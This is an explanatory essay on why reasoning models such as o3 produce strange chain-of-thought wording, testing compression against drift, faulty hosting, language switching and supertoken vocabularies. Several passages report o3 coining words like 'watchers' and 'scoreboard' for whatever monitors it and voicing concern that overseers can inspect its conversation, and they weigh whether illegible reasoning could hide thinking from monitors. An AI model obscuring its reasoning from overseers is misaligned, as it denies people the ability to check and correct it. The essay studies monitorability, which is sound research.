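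## Is the strange wording in real models a form of compression?

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes wrote strings of English words that make no sense together, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", before returning to the problem. Many people who saw the transcripts thought a length penalty had led the model to pack more meaning into fewer tokens. If so, the odd passages should be shorter than the plain English they replace.

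### What o3 and GPT-5 wrote

Much of the oddness comes from a few frequently repeated words, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text. The words also appear in fixed phrases. In one set of transcripts, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

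Other words look normal but have acquired a new use. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that made it better at solving problems. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once. A monitor could easily take "scoreboard" in its usual sense, as with the invented "harbour" code described earlier.

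GPT-5's reasoning has some of the same strange wording. The evaluation group METR published samples that include "illusions" and "overshadow", along with stray quotation marks where a word should be. METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed a test to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research, a safety group. OpenAI suggests this may not be a mistake, because "Redwood" seems to stand for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five tests of o3, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI".

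GPT-5 may not be an independent case. Outside researchers suspect that it shares a base model with o3 or was trained on o3's reasoning, and either could explain why it uses the same words. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B does not use them, so outsiders have no model with this vocabulary whose internals they can examine.

### The 14-model study

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) appeared to show that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI's models. It compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models were much more legible. Legibility was worse on harder questions, and worse in larger models than in smaller ones trained the same way.

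For R1, the study used 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero 4.59 and QwQ 3.78.

The study also tested whether the illegible text helped the models answer. It cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible part had helped. But the cut also shortened the reasoning, and a model stopped early will often fail even if the missing text was legible. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of tokens from legible reasoning.

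Another researcher tried to separate the two effects by giving QwQ complete chains of thought and having it answer from them. QwQ answered correctly more often from the less legible chains, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length.

### A fault in the hosting

R1 is an open model, so many companies host it, and the study accessed it through one of them, Targon. Some hosts configure the model badly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reports that a faulty setup can make R1 produce "token soup", text that looks like tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. This can happen in answers as well as in reasoning.

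nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with the same code and a different host, Novita.

| Result for R1 | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The original paper puts the share of highly illegible responses at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published data.)

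No response from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been worst, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This makes it unlikely that Novita was running a damaged copy of the model that happened to write more neatly.

The study's author agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper did not support some of its conclusions. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy before trusting it. He had also heard that the grader sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to using a language model as the judge.

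He did not withdraw all his claims. He thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the host, though he wasn't confident, and he was still interested in the evidence that models get some use out of illegible text. Text can be useful to a model even if clearer text would have been more useful. In a larger experiment, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely related overall.

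After the correction, the 14-model study provides little evidence about R1. OpenAI's models are therefore the main well-documented case of strange wording, and any explanation has to account for why they differ from other models.

### Four explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, and later discussion added the influence of particular training stages. Four explanations matter most to the question of compression.

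| Explanation | How the wording arises | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A length penalty rewards wordings that use fewer tokens. | Odd passages are shorter than a plain version, and removing them lowers accuracy. A stronger penalty produces more of them. |
| Semantic drift | Words change their use by small steps, and nothing in the reward corrects them. | Odd passages are about as long as a plain version. They appear with or without a length penalty. |
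| Accidental reinforcement | Useless text happens to occur in successful rollouts, so training makes it more likely. | Removing it does little or no harm. A length penalty reduces it. |
| Training history | The starting data, or a later stage such as safety training, teaches the style. | Developers' models differ for reasons unrelated to length. The style appears at a particular stage and passes to later models. |

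The predictions about length penalties are the most useful here, because compression and accidental reinforcement lead to opposite ones. If the strings are useless, a penalty should remove them.

Training accidentally reinforces useless text when that text happens to appear more often in successful attempts, perhaps because the model tends to ramble after a long stretch of good work. Suppose a model gets three of eight rollouts right, with a reward of 1 for each. Measured against the average reward of the other seven, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.71 and each wrong one has −0.43. If all eight contain the same string of nonsense, the effects on that string cancel out. If only one rollout contains it, and that rollout is correct, training makes the nonsense more likely.

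1a3orn also considers a use for the strings unrelated to their meaning. A model stuck on one approach might write filler until that approach is far back in the text, then start again. In one transcript, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and went back to the question. If so, the filler should come in long blocks, removing it should hurt performance somewhat, and a model that can break off to use a tool should need it less.

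The evidence doesn't fit deliberate concealment well. A model that uses strange words to hide its reasoning should use them most when it has something to hide. But o3 used "marinade" slightly less often in tests of its honesty and alignment (6,943 times the word's normal rate) than in the science questions.

### Do the odd words save tokens?

In most published examples, the strange wording isn't a form of compression. One user asked o3 to think about a string of its own favourite words until it worked out what they meant. The model tried ciphers and synonyms, then wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. Those 196 words hold no more information than the first 14 and an instruction to repeat them.

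One of Shannon's codes would also eliminate the fixed phrases, shortening one as common as "they parted disclaim marinade" to a single token. The individual words aren't compact either. In one transcript, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's, where most people would write "overrides". GPT-4o's tokenizer has an entry for "overshadow", but it splits "overshadows" into three tokens (overs / had / ows).

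Using words in new ways could save a few tokens. "Redwood" might replace a phrase such as "the people running this safety test", saving perhaps five tokens each time. In the published tests, "Redwood" occurs at most about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, so the saving would be less than 2 tokens in 1,000. That would barely change a length penalty, and removing a single check from the reasoning could save far more.

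DeepSeek V3.2 is a better place to look for compression. Its developer says its training included a length penalty, and its reasoning gets terser as it goes on. One researcher gave it logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. It wrote fairly complete sentences early in its reasoning, but later it used fewer forms of "to be", left out the spaces after commas, and shortened the animals' names.

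The shortened names saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while their abbreviations, "Dg" and "Fs", are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token with or without their vowels. When the researcher wrote out the words of a 92-token passage of this shorthand in full, it came to 89 tokens.

Abbreviating "dog" saves no tokens, so a model that had learned which wordings use the fewest tokens would not do it. DeepSeek V3.2 seems to be imitating hurried human notes, in which people save pen strokes and keystrokes rather than tokens. A length penalty may still have favoured that style, because leaving out verbs saves tokens. In that case the model adopted human note-taking as a whole, including the habits that don't shorten its output in tokens.

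### The entropy test

One researcher looked for compression in the statistics of the text. If reinforcement learning makes a model pack more information into each token, the entropy of its reasoning should rise.

The test compared two versions of Qwen3-4B with the same prompts and settings. One was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The other was trained only to follow instructions, so the researcher prompted it to think before answering and to put its thoughts between markers. The researcher then counted how often each token occurred in each model's reasoning and calculated the entropy of those frequencies.

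The reasoning model's entropy was about 0.7 bits per token lower. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's reasoning had markedly lower entropy than its final answers, text from its untrained base version, and the reasoning of an older instruction-tuned model with the same tokenizer. In all these comparisons, the supposedly compressed text was the least varied.

The researcher called this some evidence against compression, but not strong evidence, and gave several reasons for caution:

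- Text written for users contains variety that conveys little, such as a range of adjectives chosen because they read well. Losing it lowers entropy without making the reasoning any less dense.
- Entropy might therefore fall early in training, as the model drops this decoration, and rise later as it begins to compress the reasoning itself. A comparison of two finished models can't reveal such a curve. The researcher found no public model with many saved versions from a single training run, and could not carry out a run with enough pressure on the reasoning to be convincing.
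- Token frequencies give only an upper limit on how unpredictable a text is. A model that recites the Bible from memory uses a wide range of words, but it knows exactly what comes next.

Dropping grammatical words changes a text's token-frequency entropy. For example, if "the" makes up 6% of a text with an entropy of 9 bits, deleting every "the" raises the entropy of the remaining text to about 9.2 bits. So if Qwen's training removed small words, something else lowered the entropy by more than their removal raised it, probably the repeated checking and the narrow vocabulary of mathematical working.

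The count changes much less when steps are omitted. A chain of thought with half its steps missing can have almost the same mix of words as the full version, and steps and checks are the main things models cut under a length penalty. The test also used models that write ordinary English, so although it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not generally make reasoning denser, it can't explain why o3 wrote "marinade".

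### Newer models may be terser

More recent evidence suggests a more ordinary kind of compression. In September 2026 The Stack reported on an independent review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the review found that the model's raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Narayan also said that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, so some of the change may come from steps it no longer needs to write down. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

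*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern across developers. In its tests, weaker models tried to finish tasks using incomplete pieces of reasoning from 12 reasoning models. Across 85,000 chains of thought, the most accurate models and the most efficient ones produced the reasoning that was least useful to the weaker models. This fits the idea that saving tokens makes reasoning harder for others to follow. But a short chain of thought in perfect English can also score badly if it skips steps that a weaker reader needs.

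### What safety training did to o3

After capabilities training, OpenAI gave o3 safety training that included example chains of thought for the model to imitate. A researcher who had studied the earlier versions reported in 2026 that long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before the safety training and seemed to be a direct result of it. This surprised the researcher, who had understood from OpenAI that safety training made little difference to legibility.

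If that is right, a length penalty in the capabilities training did not directly cause the worst of o3's text. Outsiders don't know whether there was such a penalty, though some had assumed there was.

Safety training can't explain all of the strange wording, because the odd vocabulary appeared before it. In OpenAI's published excerpts from late in capabilities training, o3's reasoning includes a concern that overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation" and references to "watchers" and "illusions". The repetition and the vocabulary may therefore have different causes. The repetition looks like a side effect of a particular training stage, and the vocabulary looks like drift. Both conclusions rest on a small sample, because OpenAI has released only a few complete chains of thought from before the safety training.

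### Is readable reasoning the default?

In 2026 the debate widened from compression to what happens to reasoning if nobody works to keep it readable. Neither side argued that models were inventing a language from nothing, and both agreed that the long repetitions were probably useless.

One view is that models use the same shorthand people do, and that gibberish is a flaw that better training removes. Besides DeepSeek's abbreviations, supporters of this view point to mistakes in the Chinese words that sometimes appear in reasoning. One phrase contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, which is an easy mistake to make when typing phonetically. Since models don't type, the model must have learned the mistake from text that people typed.

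nostalgebraist finds that R1's reasoning on GPQA is long but fluent throughout, while o3's starts out odd and soon turns into strings of text about "vantage" and "illusions". Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and others reason in much more ordinary English than o3, and some of them are more capable than it is. If the strange text made o3 better at solving problems, those models should have needed something similar to surpass it.

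1a3orn also argues that models have little reason to invent private distinctions. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns that a model has picked up from its training text, and English already has a large stock of distinctions, such as the one between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one. On this view, ordinary English can also hold much more than models currently put into it, since a good essayist fits far more into a paragraph than any current model does.

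Others argue that models' reasoning drifts away from readable language by default, and that readable models are readable because developers trained them to be. Their strongest evidence is R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained that model on outcomes, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and reported that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples at the start and a reward for keeping to one language, so R1's fluency is weak evidence of how readable it would have been without them.

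Two other reports also fit drift better than compression. While training a coding model, Meta noted that gibberish usually becomes rarer at first because it lowers the reward, but can increase later if some rollouts that contain it succeed. The new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" emerged in o3 during capabilities training, before anyone had tried to adjust its reasoning for safety. In one of those tests, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the chains of thought stayed about the same length, a pattern that drift can produce but compression doesn't explain.

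Supporters of this view are suspicious of very tidy reasoning. A length penalty should at least shorten "The linter is complaining" to "linter complaining", but Claude's reasoning seldom shows even that. Training could have tidied it. For example, a grader that reads the reasoning may reward a clear style even if nobody asked it to. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders could see the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

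The first side can reasonably reply that if strange text is evidence of drift and readable text is evidence of hidden correction, no model could count against the theory. Correction also doesn't reliably produce readable text, since o3's safety training worked directly on its reasoning and seems to have made it less readable. Anthropic says it stopped deliberately training on Claude's reasoning before Claude 4.5, and the reasoning has not become noticeably stranger since. But the newer models started from examples of the older models' reasoning, and some later had their own reasoning graded by accident, so Claude is a poor test of either view.

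On present evidence, drift occurs in at least one large model, but nobody has shown that it is the default. Compression is the weakest of the four explanations for o3's strange words, because most of those words waste tokens. It better explains clipped sentences and missing steps, which are also easier to read than the strange words.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could test whether the strange wording is compression by training several copies of one model from the same starting point, some with a length penalty and some without. No grader would read the reasoning, and nothing would be filtered for style. The developer would save versions throughout training and count how often each version used words in new senses. If private wording grew only under the penalty, and used fewer tokens than a plain rewrite, compression would be the cause. If it grew at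 the same rate without the penalty, the cause would be drift. Repeating the experiment with different starting data would show how much the result depends on the model's training history.

Researchers could further test whether the odd passages are useless by replacing them with a plain paraphrase in some rollouts and with neutral filler of the same length in others, then letting the model continue. If accuracy held with the paraphrase but fell with the filler, the passages carried meaning that plain English could also carry. If accuracy held with both, the passages were either useless or useful only for the extra positions they provided, and deleting them would show which. A drop in accuracy with the paraphrase would be the most worrying result for monitoring, because it would suggest that the model used something in the strange wording that the paraphrase lost.

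## Do token costs make models switch languages?

Some reasoning models change language partway through a chain of thought, most often between Chinese and English. If a per-token penalty affects wording, a bilingual model should shift toward the language that needs fewer tokens. Language switching is a better test of this than o3's odd English vocabulary, because the same sentence can take very different numbers of tokens in two languages.

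### What one language costs relative to another

A token premium is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number it takes in English. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of models in 43 languages, Claude's highest premium was 2.71, for Thai, so a question that took 100 tokens in English would take about 271 in Thai.

Tokenizers learn from far more English than Thai, but that doesn't fully explain why the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on only one of 97 languages, using the same amount of text for every language. Among tokenizers with equal vocabulary sizes, the number of tokens for the same translated passages still varied widely.

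Part of the difference in token counts between languages comes from spaces, because merges normally stop at the edge of a word and languages use different numbers of words to express the same content. Arnett and colleagues mention a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". When they allowed merges across spaces, the average number of tokens fell and the gaps between languages narrowed. Larger vocabularies did not significantly narrow the gaps unless the vocabulary size was set separately for each language.

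Whether Chinese takes more or fewer tokens than English to say the same thing can depend on the tokenizer. Chiu ran 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. GPT-2's used 6.6 times as many tokens per character in Chinese as in English, and DeepSeek-V3's used 2.1 times as many. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites averages for GPT-4o's tokenizer of 4.75 characters per token in English and 1.33 in Chinese, a ratio of 3.6.

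These ratios are higher than the premiums because one Chinese character replaces several English letters. "I need to double-check this conclusion." has 39 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. The Chinese version, 我需要确认一下这个结论。, has 12, so each Chinese character replaces an average of 3.25 English ones. The last column of the table estimates the premium for this sentence by dividing each ratio by 3.25. The ratios are based on averages, and actual token counts for a single sentence could differ.

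| Tokenizer | Tokens per character, Chinese ÷ English | Estimated premium for the Chinese sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.1 | 0.65 |

Which language is cheaper depends on how often the model solves the task as well as how many tokens it uses. Ren and colleagues tested a social media claim that Chinese prompts cut token use by up to 40%. They gave three models 50 programming tasks in both English and Chinese. Chinese took 1.28 times as many input tokens as English with MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 times as many with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 times as many with GLM-5. All three models also solved a smaller share of the tasks in Chinese, so even GLM-5 used about 15% more input tokens per solved task. The sample is small, and API errors removed up to 11 of the 50 Chinese tasks.

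### Reasoning in another language

Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, gave three open models maths problems in English and told them to reason in one of seven other languages. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1 on the easiest and hardest of four problem sets, counting only reasoning in the requested language.

| Language of reasoning | MATH-500: tokens saved | MATH-500: accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens saved | AIME 2025: accuracy |
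|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | n/a | 75% | n/a | 66% |
| Russian | 37% | 74% | 13% | 60% |
| Chinese | 18% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| Spanish | 33% | 74% | 37% | 55% |
| Arabic | 27% | 74% | 37% | 53% |
| Turkish | 6% | 74% | 32% | 50% |
| Hindi | 18% | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Korean | 38% | 74% | 48% | 46% |

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in languages other than English saves 20% to 40% of tokens without reducing accuracy. This is true for the easier problems, but on AIME 2025 every other language scored lower than English, and Korean, which saved the most tokens, scored 20 points lower.

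The tokenizer can't explain the Spanish result. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, whose tokenizer uses about 1.1 times as many tokens per character in Spanish as in English, according to Chiu, and Spanish translations are rarely shorter than English originals. The same reasoning should have taken more tokens in Spanish, yet R1 used a third fewer, so it must have written less. Ahuja and colleagues reach the same conclusion by translating the reasoning into English. They report that it was still shorter than reasoning R1 wrote in English, although their tables don't include the translated counts.

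In one published pair of solutions, Qwen3 simplified √242 in English and in Chinese. In English it found 11√2, squared the result to check it, confirmed the factors, and then tried dividing by 11 first in case that gave a different answer. In Chinese it stopped at 11√2 without any of these checks. Models trained with length penalties also cut checks first, but nobody had trained this model to be brief. Perhaps it checks less in languages where it has seen fewer examples of checking. The lower accuracy on hard problems could come from the missing checks or from a weaker command of the language.

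The shorter reasoning was no harder to follow, at least for GPT-4o. On problems that R1 solved in both languages, GPT-4o compared the English reasoning with a translation of the reasoning in the other language and usually preferred the translation. But concision was one of its criteria, and it had also written the translations, so it may have tidied the text.

The other two models followed the language instruction less consistently. When told to use Spanish, QwQ-32B wrote only about 6% of its reasoning in Spanish, so its apparent token savings in that language are unreliable.

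Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, separate the effect of language from that of concision more directly. They trained one copy of a small Qwen3 model on 10,000 pieces of reasoning rewritten in Classical Chinese, a very terse literary language, and another on the same pieces rewritten in concise modern Chinese. On a set of exam questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model averaged 2,902 tokens and 50.9% accuracy. The Classical Chinese version averaged 458 tokens and 55.4% accuracy, while the concise modern version used even fewer tokens and scored 53.2%.

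Most of the saving therefore came from concise rewriting, and a model can get it in modern Chinese, which far more people can read. The token limit also made both trained versions look better relative to the original, which often ran out of tokens before it answered. With 6,144 tokens, the original scored 58.8% and the Classical Chinese version 55.6%.

### Mixing without a length penalty

In all these experiments, researchers chose the language, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese on its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model was rewarded for correct answers and the required format, with no length penalty. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the cap, and the average response grew steadily longer during training. Models can therefore start mixing languages when nothing rewards them for using fewer tokens.

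DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was in many languages but mainly English and Chinese. The language-consistency reward it added for R1 is a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target is English and 30 of 1,000 words are Chinese, the language reward is 0.97. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. It reports that the change slightly lowered performance, and that it accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. The formula takes little compute, but it measures only which language each word belongs to, so English nonsense such as "They parted disclaim marinade" would score a perfect 1.

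The slight loss suggests that mixing had helped, although adding any second goal to the reward might have had the same effect. It is also unclear how well the reward reduced mixing. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave both models maths problems in Chinese and found language switches in 27.1% of R1's responses and 10.9% of R1-Zero's, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would predict. They suspect this happened because their settings made the models always choose the most likely token.

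### Forbidding the switch

Li and colleagues then tested whether switching helps. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, and it switched languages in 77.4% of its responses. When they blocked every English word token but still allowed formulas, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain.

Blocking English raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model was trained on such questions mostly in Chinese and reasoned about them better in Chinese, but switched to English by default.

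Blocking tokens is a crude intervention, as the researchers acknowledge. A model about to write "Cauchy" has to continue with a token to which it gave a lower probability, and that alone could cause mistakes. They also tried a gentler method, in which a small network used the model's internal state to predict whether each possible switch would help. Steering the model with these predictions raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions, though results varied considerably between runs.

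These results concern accuracy, and switching languages can improve accuracy without saving any tokens. Reinforcement learning would then encourage switching even if using more tokens carried no penalty. Li and colleagues examined saved versions of another small model and found that it mixed languages more as training went on. Its mixed-language responses also tended to earn higher rewards than its single-language responses to the same problem.

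### The direction of the switches

Some switches save tokens. In one Chinese sentence, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. That word takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. The English word is also more precise, since one of the Chinese terms can mean "meaningless" and the other can mean "not defined yet". Either the saved token or the added precision could explain the switch.

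Switching languages could save very little, though, because the model averaged only 7.2 switches per problem in about 1,570 tokens of text. Even if every switch saved a token, the reasoning would shrink by less than half a percent. Many switches had no obvious connection to length. The model used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer", which it had probably learned from examples. Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

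R1 provides stronger evidence against the idea that models switch languages to save tokens. It switched from Chinese to English in 27.1% of its responses to Chinese problems, and never switched in its responses to the English versions. By the estimate above, Chinese takes about a third fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer, so a model trying to save tokens should have switched from English to Chinese.

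*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that models given prompts in most other languages reason mainly in English, and that when they switch, they often translate part of the prompt into a language with more training text. The paper compares this to people falling back on their stronger language. But languages with more training text usually also have more vocabulary entries, and so need fewer tokens, which means a switch from Thai to English could reflect either advantage. The R1 case is informative because the two advantages conflict there, and the model used the language it probably knew better.

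Claude's results in *mmPISA-bench* don't suggest that it avoids languages that take more tokens either. At the same effort setting, it wrote 2.01 times as many output tokens for Thai questions as for English ones, and languages with longer questions generally had longer outputs. If Claude always reasoned in English to save tokens, the language of the question should have affected output length less, unless Claude also had to think longer about questions in Thai.

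### GPT-5.3-Codex

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a nearly final version of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The new model's share was about 34 times GPT-5's, but still a small fraction of its reasoning.

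According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones. A monitor that knows the language could read sentences containing them without much trouble. The foreign words were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

Switching languages would save few tokens, although coherent substitutions are what we would expect if the model were choosing words that take fewer tokens. Even if each foreign token replaced two English ones, the reasoning would be only about half a percent shorter. If the words were Chinese, most would probably save nothing, since a two-character word takes 1.5 tokens on average with GPT-4o's tokenizer and a common English word takes one. Loops waste far more tokens than any substitution could save. The link between foreign words and loops fits better with a model that has lost its usual style, much as QwQ-32B-Preview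 changed language when it was stuck. We can't tell from Apollo's figures whether the loops cause the foreign words or something else causes both.

### Changing the price alone

No study described here changed only the number of tokens a language needs. Arnett and colleagues changed token counts but trained no language models. Li and Zhou kept the model and the training method constant but changed the wording. Chiu found that models do better in languages where more words are single tokens, but warns that those languages may also have more training text. Chiu also mentions TokSuite, a set of 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Researchers could train these models further with a length penalty and see whether each one favors the languages its tokenizer encodes in fewer tokens.

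A test that kept the same tokenizer would take less compute. A developer could train two copies of a bilingual model with a length penalty that counts each Chinese token twice for one copy and each English token twice for the other. Both copies would start with the same knowledge of each language, so a difference in how they mixed the languages would have to come from the penalty.

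## What happens when reasoning is given a different vocabulary?

Developers can also change how many tokens a phrase takes by adding entries to the vocabulary. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao and colleagues gave three reasoning models 250 new entries each, mostly for phrases the models often wrote, such as "Wait, if" and "Let's check". The models then used 8.1% fewer tokens on average, and their reasoning stayed in ordinary English.

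### Stock phrases and problem-specific content

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between structural and organic tokens. Structural tokens belong to stock phrases that organize the reasoning, such as "Wait, hold on" or "let us verify", and carry little information about the problem. Organic tokens make up the content specific to the problem, such as equations, intermediate results and changes of direction.

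A supertoken is a single vocabulary entry for a whole phrase. It should save tokens with little downside if the rest of the phrase is easy to predict from its first word. In 10,000 of QwQ-32B's responses, tokens outside the chosen phrases had an average entropy of 1.27 bits, compared with 1.11 bits for the first token of a phrase and 1.03 for the later ones. The three averages fell in the same order when Qwen3-30B scored QwQ's text.

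The split is less sharp than the two names suggest, since 1.03 bits is only 19% below 1.27 bits. In phrases of 16 tokens or more, the later tokens had 79% lower entropy than tokens outside the phrases, but in phrases of three tokens there was almost no difference. Also, 36 of the 250 supertokens are digits or single-letter variables rather than stock phrases, and many of them include the space or comma before the character.

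### How a model learns the new entries

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers problems from a public collection called OpenThoughts3, and the researchers collect its reasoning.
2. They look for sequences of tokens that often occur together, including sequences that cross the spaces between words. Each response can add at most ten to the count for any sequence, so one repetitive response can't dominate.
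3. They filter out sequences that don't look like reasoning phrases and keep the 250 most frequent of the rest.
4. They add these to the vocabulary, which grows from 151,669 entries to 151,919 for the two Qwen-family models. A model represents each entry as a long list of numbers, and each supertoken starts with the average of the lists for its parts.
5. They rewrite about 114,000 training examples with the supertokens and train the model to imitate them. This step adjusts only the new entries, the first three layers and the last layer.

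A lighter version of the last step, which trains small add-on matrices instead of whole layers, taught QwQ-32B to use supertokens but not to save tokens. On MATH-500, supertokens made up 10.6% of its output, almost the same as with the full method, but the model wrote 4,427 tokens per problem instead of 4,183. Every supertoken replaces at least two ordinary tokens, so the model must have written more text.

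### Why the text stays in English

Each supertoken has a fixed spelling, which the tokenizer prints whenever the model picks that token. The sentence "Wait, if n = 3, the problem says n is even." takes 14 tokens if every word, number and symbol is one token. It takes nine with two of the supertokens in the study, "Wait, if" and ", the problem says", and a reader sees the same text. A monitoring model doesn't need the new vocabulary, because it receives the text and splits it with its own tokenizer.

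The supertokens can also show what kind of step a model is taking in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues sorted the supertokens into categories such as backtracking, checking and changing strategy. Correct responses were three times as likely as incorrect ones to go from rereading the problem to a new strategy, while incorrect responses more often went from rereading to expressions of doubt. The researchers acknowledge that searching ordinary text for the same phrases would also find these patterns, and they did not test whether the patterns can predict a wrong answer.

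### How much could supertokens save?

Zhao and colleagues estimate the largest possible saving with this formula:

Δ = ρ(1 − h / log₂|V|)

Here ρ is the share of tokens that fall inside the chosen phrases, h is the average entropy of those tokens, and log₂|V| is the most information one token could carry. For QwQ-32B, ρ is 15.2%. The tokens in the phrases carry about 6% of the information they could, so h / log₂|V| is about 0.06 and Δ is 15.2% × (1 − 0.06), or about 14.3%.

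The supertokens can't reach this ceiling, because each phrase still takes up one token. In a smaller sample of QwQ's responses, 7.0% of all tokens began a phrase and 8.2% continued one, so replacing every phrase with a supertoken removes only the 8.2%. Swapping the supertokens into 200 existing responses saved 7.6%.

The entropy term also does little to identify good phrases. Tokens outside the phrases use only about 7% of their capacity, so the formula would rate them nearly as compressible as the phrases themselves. The ceiling is low because the 250 phrases cover only a small part of the text.

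### Results on three models

The researchers tested QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on five sets of maths problems, running each test five times. The table gives the change in tokens, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Test | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −6.5% (+0.2) | −6.5% (−1.0) | −17.0% (+3.5) |
| AIME 2025 | −10.6% (+3.5) | −5.0% (+0.1) | −17.1% (−1.1) |
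| MATH-500 | −5.8% (−0.1) | −11.6% (+1.1) | −5.9% (−3.3) |
| Minerva | +1.8% (−0.5) | −0.7% (−0.4) | −3.5% (−0.2) |
| OlympiadBench | −3.4% (+0.7) | −7.0% (+1.5) | 0.0% (−1.5) |

The 8.1% average gives more weight to tests with long responses. A simple average of the 15 changes in the table is 6.6%.

Training on new examples can by itself shorten a model's reasoning, so the researchers also trained the models on the same examples without supertokens. This reduced length by only 0.47% on average, which is good evidence that the saving came from the vocabulary and that the models wrote about as much text as before on average.

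Some results differ from the average, though. On OlympiadBench, 11.4% of the DeepSeek model's tokens were supertokens, yet its token count didn't change. Its reasoning would have been at least 11% longer than before if it were written out in the old vocabulary.

The evidence that accuracy held up is weaker. A small test can easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant drop doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether they could rule out a change of more than two points in either direction. They could in three of the 15 cases (QwQ-32B on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and Qwen3-30B on MATH-500). Eleven cases were inconclusive. For example, the DeepSeek model's result on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 is compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of nine. The remaining case, the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, showed a real loss of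 3.3 points, which the researchers can't explain.

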